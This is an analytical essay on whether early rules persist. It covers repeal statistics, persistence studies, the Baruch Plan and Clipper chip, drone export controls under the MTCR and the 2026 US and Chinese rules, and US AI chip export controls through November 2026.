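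A landmark law's chance of repeal rises for about its first ten years (five Congresses) and then falls steadily, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*. Ragusa attributes the fall to entrenchment, which we would expect from Pierson's argument about increasing returns, but the same pattern can appear without entrenchment.

Suppose that half of a hundred laws are weak, with a 50 per cent chance of repeal in each decade, and the other half are strong, with a 5 per cent chance. Congress would repeal about 28 per cent of the laws in the first decade, 21 per cent of the remainder in the second and 15 per cent of what was left in the third. The rate falls because most of the weak laws are repealed early, even though no individual law becomes harder to repeal. Researchers would therefore need more than a falling repeal rate to show that age itself protects a law.

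Congress can also change a law without repealing it, by amending it, cutting its funding or failing to renew it. Brenner and Fazekas point out in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* that governments in Europe frequently modify laws shortly after enactment. A law may therefore lose much of its original content without being counted as repealed.

### Effects that seem to last for centuries

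Some economists claim to have found much longer effects. In persistence studies, they compare many places and find that conditions centuries ago, such as the form of colonial rule, predict income or trust today. Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, doubts many of these results because places resemble their neighbours.

Suppose an old kingdom covered the northern half of a country, and the north is richer today. If the northern districts are all much alike, and so are the southern ones, data on 200 districts provide little more evidence that the kingdom made a difference than a comparison of two places would. Anything else that differs between north and south, such as rainfall or distance from a port, would explain the gap equally well. Standard calculations that treat each district as independent make the result look far more certain than it is.

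In slides for *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly suggests that the published results may be "too good to be true". Of 25 studies in leading journals, 14 reported a t statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) above 3.3. If the calculations were right, chance alone would produce one that large only about once in a thousand tries. When Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to the 25 studies, the effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

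Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested the problem with artificial data. He generated random values for points on a map so that nearby points had similar values, then used one set of these values to "explain" another. The two sets were unrelated, yet the usual calculations often found a highly significant relationship between them. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, use the same idea as a placebo test. They replace the historical variable with this kind of artificial noise. If the noise predicts modern incomes about as well as the historical variable did, the original result is not convincing.

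Defenders of persistence studies can reply that these checks may also remove real effects. If the kingdom enriched the whole north, a researcher who compares only neighbouring northern districts will miss that effect. Some studies also use sharper comparisons. The economist Melissa Dell (2010) studied the mita, a system of forced mining labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia until 1812. She compared places just inside its boundary in Peru with places just outside, much as Freitas-Groff compared narrow winners with narrow losers. She found that household consumption was still about a quarter lower inside. Comparing places across a boundary reduces the problem, although places on the same side are still neighbours.

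Distant history may still have an effect despite Kelly's criticism, since a result can fail a significance test and still be true. But the criticism makes the literature as a whole much weaker support for claims about technology policy. It also suggests caution about the Black Death example that Nagar and Eaves borrowed, which compares Eastern with Western Europe and so amounts to two observations. The criticism applies much less to the close-vote results, because whether a policy narrowly passes or fails depends far less on geography.

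### Choosing a precedent

Most writers on AI policy use none of these methods. They choose an earlier technology that resembles AI, describe what happened to its early rules and expect something similar. This argument is sound only if the features the two technologies share caused the earlier outcome, and if the writer did not choose the cases for their outcomes. Like Kaufman's list of agencies, a list of regimes that people still remember omits those that ended early.

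Writers have many precedents to choose from. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI Is Like…* (2023) and warned against using them uncritically in law and regulation. Each suggests a different policy. For instance, people who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to want international control, which sounds absurd if AI is compared to electricity.

Schiff uses analogies more carefully, taking aviation, climate policy, organic food and open-source software as possible models for governing AI and describing the limitations of each as well as its appeal. Aviation, for example, combines strict enforcement with international coordination through a UN agency. Readers can use such analogies to identify arrangements that might work together, without assuming that AI will follow the same history.

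Chatham House, a London think tank, looked for lessons in three earlier crises and deliberately included a failure. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments strengthened bank regulation and created the Financial Stability Board, which still matters almost twenty years later. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, led to reforms in Britain but few international ones. COVID-19 did far more harm than either but led to few lasting international arrangements.

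Chatham House concludes that lasting reform is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, its causes are clear, technical experts have authority and suitable institutions already exist. Those conditions are plausible, but three crises are too few to show which of the four matter. Adding a failure makes the comparison fairer but still leaves too few cases to tell.

### Two early regimes that failed

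The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put nuclear energy under international control while only one country had the bomb. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from the uranium mines onwards, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

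The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that being first is not enough to make a policy last. The United States, then the leading power, proposed the plan within a year of Hiroshima, with help from some of the scientists who had built the bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted, came more than twenty years later and asked for much less, since it let five countries keep their weapons. In a 2021 study of the plan written with AI in mind, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Better terms would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had his own bomb programme.

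The Clipper chip was an attempt to set an early domestic standard. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls while still allowing lawful wiretaps. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The public did not have to use the chip, but officials hoped that government purchases would create a market for it. In 1994 they made the design a federal standard.

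Hardly anyone else wanted it, because buyers had little reason to choose a product with a built-in way for the government to listen. Foreign customers had even less reason, and free encryption software was already circulating on the internet. Also in 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the wiretap feature. The chip checked the data meant for investigators with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try forgeries until one passed. Within a few years the government had moved on to other ways of obtaining keys.

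The Baruch Plan and the Clipper chip are evidence against the broader claim that whoever proposes terms first will set them. They don't show that rules fail to persist once people rely on them, because governments never adopted the Baruch Plan and few people used Clipper. Both ideas came back in other forms, like the proposals that narrowly lost in Freitas-Groff's study. The IAEA took up international inspection on a smaller scale, and governments still ask technology companies for access to encrypted messages.

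### Where AI differs

The usual comparisons fit AI badly in several respects. Private companies do most of the leading research and, as Schiff notes, hold much of the information that regulators would need. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories it was offering to place under international control. To make a similar offer for advanced AI, a government would first have to take control of the technology from companies or persuade them to cooperate.

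AI also has far more uses than a nuclear reactor or a satellite. A rule on general-purpose models affects hospitals, banks and armies at the same time, so more people may come to depend on it, but more will also find that it does not suit them. It is therefore hard to say whether AI's range of uses will strengthen early rules or weaken them. AI models are also harder to monitor than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh at a limited number of sites. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can make copies that nobody can count. In this respect the Clipper chip is a closer precedent than the NPT, though training an advanced model still takes large numbers of chips, which governments can track more easily than copies of a model because chips are physical goods.

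Speed may be the most important difference. Schiff writes that European officials who had worked on AI rules for years were "largely blindsided" when generative AI became popular in late 2022, and had to revise their approach quickly. Arthur's model suggests that fast change could make an early standard either harder or easier to replace. If many firms adopt a standard quickly, it may gain a decisive lead before regulators know whether it is any good. But if new kinds of AI system keep replacing the old ones, firms may never invest enough in an early standard to make it hard to abandon.

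## Have drone export rules decided who supplies drones, and on what terms?

The main international rule on exporting drones has changed far less than drones have. The United States and six allies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The rule covered missiles that could carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km, far enough to matter even in a small region. The founders included drones because a drone loaded with a warhead can make the same one-way trip as a missile. Most drones at the time carried cameras or served as targets for gunnery practice.

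Any system that can carry 500 kg for 300 km belongs to Category I, the most sensitive group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), governments should apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer wants them for, and approve them only on "rare occasions". They may never export factories for making these systems. Category II includes any other drone that can fly 300 km, however little it carries. Governments should still consider the risks of selling one but have much more freedom to approve the sale.

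Range here means the farthest a drone could fly in one direction on its fuel, even if its operator would lose radio contact much sooner. Officials also allow for trade-offs between range and payload, so a drone that normally carries 400 kg may still fall into Category I if it could carry 500 kg by carrying less fuel. The Reaper, a large American armed drone, carries about 1,700 kg, clearly above the 500 kg line, while Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kg and is clearly below it.

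### How Washington got round the line

By the 2010s, militaries were using armed drones in place of manned aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. In 2017 the United States began asking its MTCR partners to relax the regime's limits on drone exports. Its 2018 proposal would have moved slower drones into the less restricted Category II, on the grounds that cruise missiles are usually fast. The MTCR makes decisions by consensus, and its members did not agree to the change.

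In July 2020 the Trump administration, acting alone, announced that it would treat certain Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II, so the Reaper no longer faced a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department changed its own licensing rules to match in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones case by case, much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. This change also opened the way for exports of faster, jet-powered models.

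The United States did more than any other country to create the MTCR's 1987 threshold, but it no longer applies that threshold to drones in the original way. Because the MTCR is informal, the United States could make this change without withdrawing from anything or asking Congress, whose law on satellite exports had taken fifteen years to undo. The threshold is still in the MTCR's text, so a study that counted surviving rules would record it as a success despite this change.

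The American reinterpretation may have influenced other members' export decisions. Turkey, which joined the MTCR in 1997, has exported the Akıncı, a drone with a payload of about 1,500 kg, to several countries, and in 2023 it agreed a large sale to Saudi Arabia. Turkey might have made these sales anyway, but the reinterpretation made it harder for the United States to object.

### Who sells armed drones?

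In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They found that 11 of the 18 countries that gained armed drones after 2010 had bought them from China, and that autocracies became more likely than democracies to obtain them after China entered the market.

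They attribute much of this change to supply, since China would sell to governments that the United States refused. Demand may also have changed, because several Middle Eastern governments were fighting insurgents or intervening in civil wars after 2011 and had new reasons to want armed drones. The data end just before Turkey's largest sales.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. These shares add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost none for Israel or Iran, although both have supplied armed drones. The percentages are better read as a comparison of three suppliers than as shares of the whole market.

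Counting sales also gives a small order the same weight as a large one. Poland paid about $270 million for 24 TB2s in 2021, while India agreed in 2024 to pay more than $3 billion for 31 MQ-9Bs, a newer relative of the Reaper. The American share would probably be much larger if measured by value. But a supplier's influence over how armies fight may depend more on how many countries it supplies than on how much they spend.

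### Did American restraint create its rivals?

Many people in the American drone industry argue that US export rules decided who supplies drones. They say that Washington refused to sell, so buyers went to China and Turkey, which used the income to build industries that the United States can no longer displace. If they are right, an early export rule gave a lasting strategic advantage to China and Turkey rather than the United States.

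Some countries that couldn't get the drones they wanted from the United States bought Chinese ones or built their own. Jordan asked for American Predators, was refused, and bought Chinese CH-4s. The United Arab Emirates could buy only an unarmed version of the Predator, so it bought armed drones from China. Turkey wanted armed American drones to use against Kurdish militants, but opposition in Congress blocked the sale. Turkish officials and executives have often said that this made them determined to build their own.

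But Turkey was already developing drones when Congress refused. Turkish Aerospace Industries began work on its Anka in 2004, and Baykar, which makes the TB2, was supplying small drones to the Turkish army in the same decade. The refusal probably made the government more willing to pay for an armed model, but Turkey would probably have had a drone industry anyway.

The MTCR explains even less of Turkey's success, because the presumption of denial never applied to the TB2. It also didn't apply to the Predator, which could carry only about 200 kg. The Chinese CH-4 carries 345 kg, and the Wing Loong II, another popular Chinese model, has an advertised payload of 480 kg, just under the limit. The MTCR left Washington free to approve sales of drones this size, but American officials and legislators refused them for other reasons, including Israel's security and the risk that buyers would misuse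 the drones.

The companies' choice of product also mattered. The US Air Force received its last Predator in 2011 and moved to the Reaper, leaving American manufacturers without a cheap armed drone to sell. By common estimates, a TB2 costs about $5 million and a Reaper about $30 million. Countries such as Ethiopia and Mali could not have afforded many Reapers, and the US government would probably not have sold them any under either version of the rule.

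The TB2 also had a battlefield record, which buyers could see on video. Turkish drones destroyed Syrian armour in early 2020, and TB2s helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia that autumn. Countries with other options then ordered the TB2, including Poland, a NATO member that could have bought American drones.

If the rule had been the main obstacle, American sales should have risen after it was relaxed in 2020. Late that year the Trump administration approved the sale of up to 18 MQ-9Bs to the United Arab Emirates, but the Emiratis suspended talks a year later, partly because of the conditions Washington attached. India's order took until 2024. This slow response suggests that price and conditions mattered more than the rule. But it could also have occurred because buyers had established relationships with other suppliers during the years of refusal, and the two explanations are hard to separate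 with so few sales.

Some buyers changed suppliers, which counts against lock-in. Jordan offered its CH-4s for sale in 2019. The same year, American inspectors reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully fit to fly. A country that buys a poor drone has a strong reason to switch suppliers, even after paying to train its crews.

American restraint in exporting drones probably gave China some early customers and encouraged Turkey to arm its drones sooner, but it does not explain why the TB2 sold so well. Broader American policy explains more than the MTCR threshold does.

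### The 2026 rules on civilian drones

China leads the civilian drone market. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's small camera drones, and it won that position mainly through price and quality. The United States nevertheless controlled exports of many ordinary commercial drones until 2026, because they met a definition that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on. A drone needed a licence for export to most countries if it could stay in the air for at least an hour, or at least 30 minutes if it could also fly steadily in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h).

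In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make civilian drones easier to export. The first resulting rule took effect on 20 January 2026. Under the rule, drones that fly for less than an hour no longer need a licence for export to most Wassenaar countries (Federal Register, 2026). Some larger models, such as long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers, can go to close partners under a licence exception, provided they cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km. Exporters who use the exception must still notify and report to the government. The department expected the changes to save only 30 licence applications a year.

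The second rule, effective on 13 August, went much further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), it raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours and dropped the gust test. It also lifted controls on related software and technology and on many minor parts. *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) gives the official reasoning that drones at the old thresholds are now easy to buy around the world, so the controls no longer kept them from anyone.

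Exporters still need a licence to supply certain military users. Drones with sensitive equipment, such as some lasers and thermal cameras, also remain under strict control, however short their flight time, because an adversary could otherwise buy a cheap drone and remove the camera.

Drones that fly for three hours or more almost certainly fall under National Security Column 1, which means that exporting them to nearly every country requires a licence. The law firm Steptoe (2026) and an Arnold & Porter article on Mondaq (2026) both put them there. A copy of Steptoe's text on Mondaq puts them in Column 2, which would exempt most Wassenaar members, but the official texts support Column 1. The January rule kept all drones with an endurance of an hour or more in Column 1, and the Bureau's summary of the August rule lists no change for those above the new threshold.

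On the day the August rule took effect, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones. Since 3 September, drones weighing more than 25 kg at take-off have faced a 100 per cent tariff and most lighter ones 25 per cent. Rates are lower for several allies if nearly all the critical components come from those countries or the United States. American makers gained easier access to foreign buyers and more protection at home. The tariffs may hurt exports, however, if duties on components raise the price of American drones abroad.

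### China eases drones and tightens parts

China has revised its own drone export controls several times. In 2023 it restricted exports of long-range drones, citing the war in Ukraine. A year later it lifted temporary restrictions on civilian drones but added equipment such as infrared cameras and targeting lasers to its control list, Fortune (2024) reported. On 5 August 2026 it ordered strict case-by-case reviews of exports of controlled drones, parts and technology to the United States and ruled out simplified procedures for them, according to MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026).

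Broader rules took effect on 18 November 2026. Chinese state media called them an adjustment, as in Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), while newspapers elsewhere called them a tightening. Both are partly right, because the rules ease controls on complete drones and strengthen them on important components, as an engineer at a state research institute explained in Global Times' *How China’s drone export control adjustments help balance development and security* (2026). Manufacturers of drones that fly for 30 minutes to three hours can now register a shipment and send it without waiting for a full licence.

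| Civilian drone | United States before 2026 | United States since August 2026 | China since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies 30 to 60 minutes, copes with strong gusts | Licence for most countries | No licence for most countries | Registration before each export |
| Flies 1 to 3 hours | Licence for most countries | No licence for most countries | Registration, if it copes with strong gusts |
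| Flies 3 hours or more | Licence for most countries | Licence for most countries | Licence |
| Range of 300 km or more | Licence for most countries | Licence, or an exception for close partners if it cannot carry 500 kg that far | Licence |

China's new list of drone export controls includes engines, autopilots, radio equipment and software. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Китай ужесточил контроль за экспортом беспилотников* mentions piston engines above 16 kW and jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust. The Hong Kong news service etnet's *《中國要聞》三部門：優化調整無人機出口管制措施，維護國家安全和利益* (2026) adds brushless motors, speed controllers and carbon-fibre propellers. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they check a doubtful declaration.

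China, the leading drone producer outside the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines. The 300 km range in its export rules matches the MTCR's, and its 30-minute and 25-knot gust tests match Wassenaar's. China still uses the gust test, which the United States has dropped. This is good evidence that an early definition can spread beyond the group that wrote it and become a norm. It does not show that China accepts the purposes behind the definitions, since China decides for itself which export applications to approve.

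### What leverage does a supplier gain?

A drone buyer depends on its supplier for spare parts, software updates and usually munitions. A supplier could use this dependence to influence the buyer, but the research gives little reason to assume it will succeed. Buyers of American drones are also legally required to use them as agreed and get permission before passing them on, and may have to accept inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service.

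In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li found that governments that received more American military aid tended to cooperate less with the United States. One explanation is that a government that knows Washington needs it can take the aid without giving much in return. The United States may also give more aid to difficult partners, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a country that supplies arms can't assume that the recipient will obey. The study covers military aid in general, and a drone buyer that pays full price may feel even less obliged.

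Threats to cut off components can have a quicker effect. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports to Turkey of the camera systems used on the TB2 drone while it investigated their use in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia, and it cancelled the permits in April 2021. The Turkish firm Aselsan supplied a replacement, which kept production going and reduced Canada's leverage. Canada allowed the exports again in January 2024, after Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

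China's position is stronger because it makes many of the parts. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio depended on China for batteries and had to ration them to one per drone while it looked for other suppliers. Both sides in the war in Ukraine also rely on Chinese components, according to the Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the November rules because they cover the jet engines in some Russian attack drones. He also listed parts they don't cover, such as anti-jamming antennas and navigation modules.

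China may therefore gain more leverage from motors and batteries than from complete drones. But using that leverage gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, as Canada discovered. How long the leverage lasts depends on how quickly others can make the parts at a tolerable price. That could take years for batteries and small motors, which Chinese factories make at much lower cost.

### A declaration without the main sellers

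The United States also tried to set a norm specifically for armed drones. In October 2016 the Obama administration issued a joint declaration, about a page long, on their export and use, and 53 governments eventually signed it. Signatories agreed that international law applies to armed drones, that exporters should consider a buyer's record of respecting its obligations, and that governments should be open about their sales where appropriate. They also promised to continue discussing the subject.

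China, Israel, Russia and France did not sign the declaration. Talks on more detailed standards began in 2017 but produced no published agreement, and the first Trump administration was more interested in increasing exports. The declaration contained no inspections or penalties. It also offered sellers nothing in return for giving up a customer, which makes it more like the Clipper chip than the NPT.

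A stricter text might have done more, but it would probably have attracted fewer signatures. By 2016 China was already selling armed drones widely, so the best time for an agreement among exporters may have passed. A few years earlier, only a handful of countries made armed drones, and they saw little need to limit themselves.

### The argument over loosening

People who want looser rules argue that the 1987 threshold restricts aircraft it was never meant for. A Reaper takes off from a runway, returns to base and does much the same work as a manned aircraft that the MTCR does not cover. They add that refusing a sale no longer keeps a drone from the buyer, who can go to Turkey or China, while an American sale at least includes monitoring and training. In reports published in 2014 and 2018, RAND, an American research organisation, also played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into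 cruise missiles.

That last argument is weaker now that Russia launches large numbers of one-way attack drones based on Iran's Shahed, which are in effect cheap cruise missiles. In November 2026 Ukraine's prime minister said that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered ones that month, compared with 530 in August. These weapons show that a slow drone can serve as a missile, although they carry conventional explosives and were designed for one-way attacks, so they aren't evidence that anyone has converted a Reaper. The early Shaheds fly at less than 200 km/h and carry well under 500 kg, so they wouldn't count as especially dangerous under either the 2020 speed test or the Category I threshold.

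Opponents of loosening the rules worry more about precedent than about the Reaper itself. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for conventionally armed missiles, which armies also increasingly use. If the United States can reinterpret the rule for a product it wants to sell, other members, including Russia, can do the same. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers consider the MTCR's standards effective, and that reputation would be hard to rebuild if lost.

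They also point to the people armed drones kill. In *Death on Delivery* (2025), the British campaign group Drone Wars counted at least 943 civilians killed in 50 drone strikes by African armed forces in the three years to November 2024. Many of these strikes involved Turkish or Chinese drones. Supporters of looser rules take this as proof that American restraint protected no one, while opponents see it as the result of suppliers competing for sales without asking how buyers will use the weapons.

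The disagreement depends largely on whether a refused buyer can get something similar elsewhere. Buyers of medium-sized armed drones clearly can, so an American refusal now does little except keep the United States out of the sale. Advanced jet-powered combat drones still have few sellers, and most customers are allies or close partners of the country that makes them. Restraint could still slow the spread of these drones, but the September 2025 decision relaxed the American rule for them too.

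## Do AI chip controls preserve an American lead or build a Chinese industry?

When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies had no comparable alternative. Nvidia, a California company, designed most of the chips used to train large AI models. Supporters of the controls expect them to preserve an American lead in AI. Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect them to create a Chinese chip industry that will eventually compete with American companies everywhere. Washington has changed the rules so often since 2022 that it is hard to tell who is right.

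### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but much the same computing power as its restricted chips.

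In October 2023 the Bureau replaced its test of connection speed with one of performance density, roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area. It also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 kept it just inside the new limits.

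| Date | American decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China | The Bureau tightened the rules in October 2023 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | A stop to H20 sales to China | The administration allowed sales again in July 2025 |
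| December 2025 | Permission in principle to sell the more powerful H200 to China | Case-by-case review began in January 2026, but few chips arrived |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large capacity to Chinese companies | The rule took effect on 19 November |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for 18 close partners and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. It would also have controlled the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). One aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining computing power through other countries. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's podcast on the rule, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts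 of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Policy on direct sales to China changed just as often. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and the government would take a 25 per cent fee. A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. By May the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that suppliers had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). None of the H200s had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce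 official said very few had. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in a foreign data centre. The October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting. The Bureau had also advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

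The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts these rentals. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. If the data centre won't disclose enough about its customers, the Bureau presumes the exporter knows. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing power used only for recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

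The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a close figure of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies about 36,000 TPP each and matches Nvidia's newer B200. It therefore takes fewer chips to reach the limit with each generation.

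A data centre that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies supplies them with 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. Chips rented to other customers don't count. If the centre shares workloads with a second one that rents Chinese companies 300 more, the Bureau adds the two together, and the combined 12.6 million TPP requires a licence.

This limit allows little computing power for training a leading model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, to train the V3 model it released in December 2024. The limit is also less than a thousandth of the computing power that the Commerce Department had licensed for direct sale to China by May 2026. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit at each of many unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

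Politics explains why licences for sales were generous while rentals were strictly limited. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, and the Treasury had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly. Huang had resigned on 12 November after newspapers reported an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy prompted the rule. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned.

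The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, bringing the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters do not need these licences if they report their purchases, so American cloud providers now have an advantage over local competitors in those five countries. The title is partly accurate. The Trump administration abolished the Biden administration's country tiers and controls on model weights, but it then extended licensing to more countries by a different route.

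It is uncertain whether the Bureau has the legal authority to control rentals. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out these doubts and adds that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than 24 million TPP without a licence as a small order. The Bureau now maintains that some rentals have required a licence since 2023, such as when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's capacity.

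The rule was still in force in early December, and the Bureau is accepting comments until January 2027. Since issuing it, the government has put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Several bills in Congress would go further, and one would let Congress review licences for advanced chips. If Congress writes such controls into law, later presidents may find them as hard to relax as the satellite rule.

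### Denial and dependence

Two theories explain how chip policy could give the United States a lasting advantage, and they imply opposite policies. According to the denial theory, a lead in computing power grows over time because companies with more chips can train better models, earn more from them and spend the money on the next generation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, made this case against the H200 sales in December 2025. He wrote that total computing power would "remain the engine of progress", according to *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* in The Straits Times. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, thinks that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years and selling American chips would help China greatly in the meantime.

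A lead in chips does not always grow, however. Suppose American developers use five times as much computing power each year as the year before, and Chinese developers always have a fifth as much as the Americans. The Chinese developers then stay one year behind. The delay grows only if their share falls. If that share fell to a twenty-fifth, perhaps because American companies earned enough from their models to expand faster, the Chinese developers would be two years behind.

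According to the dependence theory, the United States gains more by selling. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and their existing code, tools and training make it hard to switch. These are increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. In his model, a ban on option A would send every new adopter to option B, which would improve as more people adopted it. Trump argued that selling H200s would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to expand its own industry. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial services company, compared the approach to that of a drug dealer, who gains power over customers once they are hooked. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales*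 (2026) reports his remark and the arguments of Huang and Amodei.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

| | Denial predicts | Dependence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| While controls are in force | Chinese developers lack chips, and their models fall further behind | Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, which improve quickly |
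| When the United States sells again | Chinese models catch up faster | Chinese developers return to Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers lose orders |
| In the long run | American companies keep the best models | American companies keep the chip and software market, and Washington can threaten to cut off supplies |

The two predictions in the first row can both come true. Controls might hold back Chinese AI models for several years and also help Chinese chipmakers grow. A government would then have to decide whether the early delay was worth the later competition.

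### What happened to Nvidia's sales

Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero, a figure repeated in VOA's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (2026). Yet companies headquartered in China still provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 per cent of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Both figures can be true if Huang meant AI chips sold inside China, because Chinese companies can also put Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and buy its other products.

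The American and Chinese governments both helped close the Chinese market to American AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Beijing had banned China's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales that Washington had already approved.

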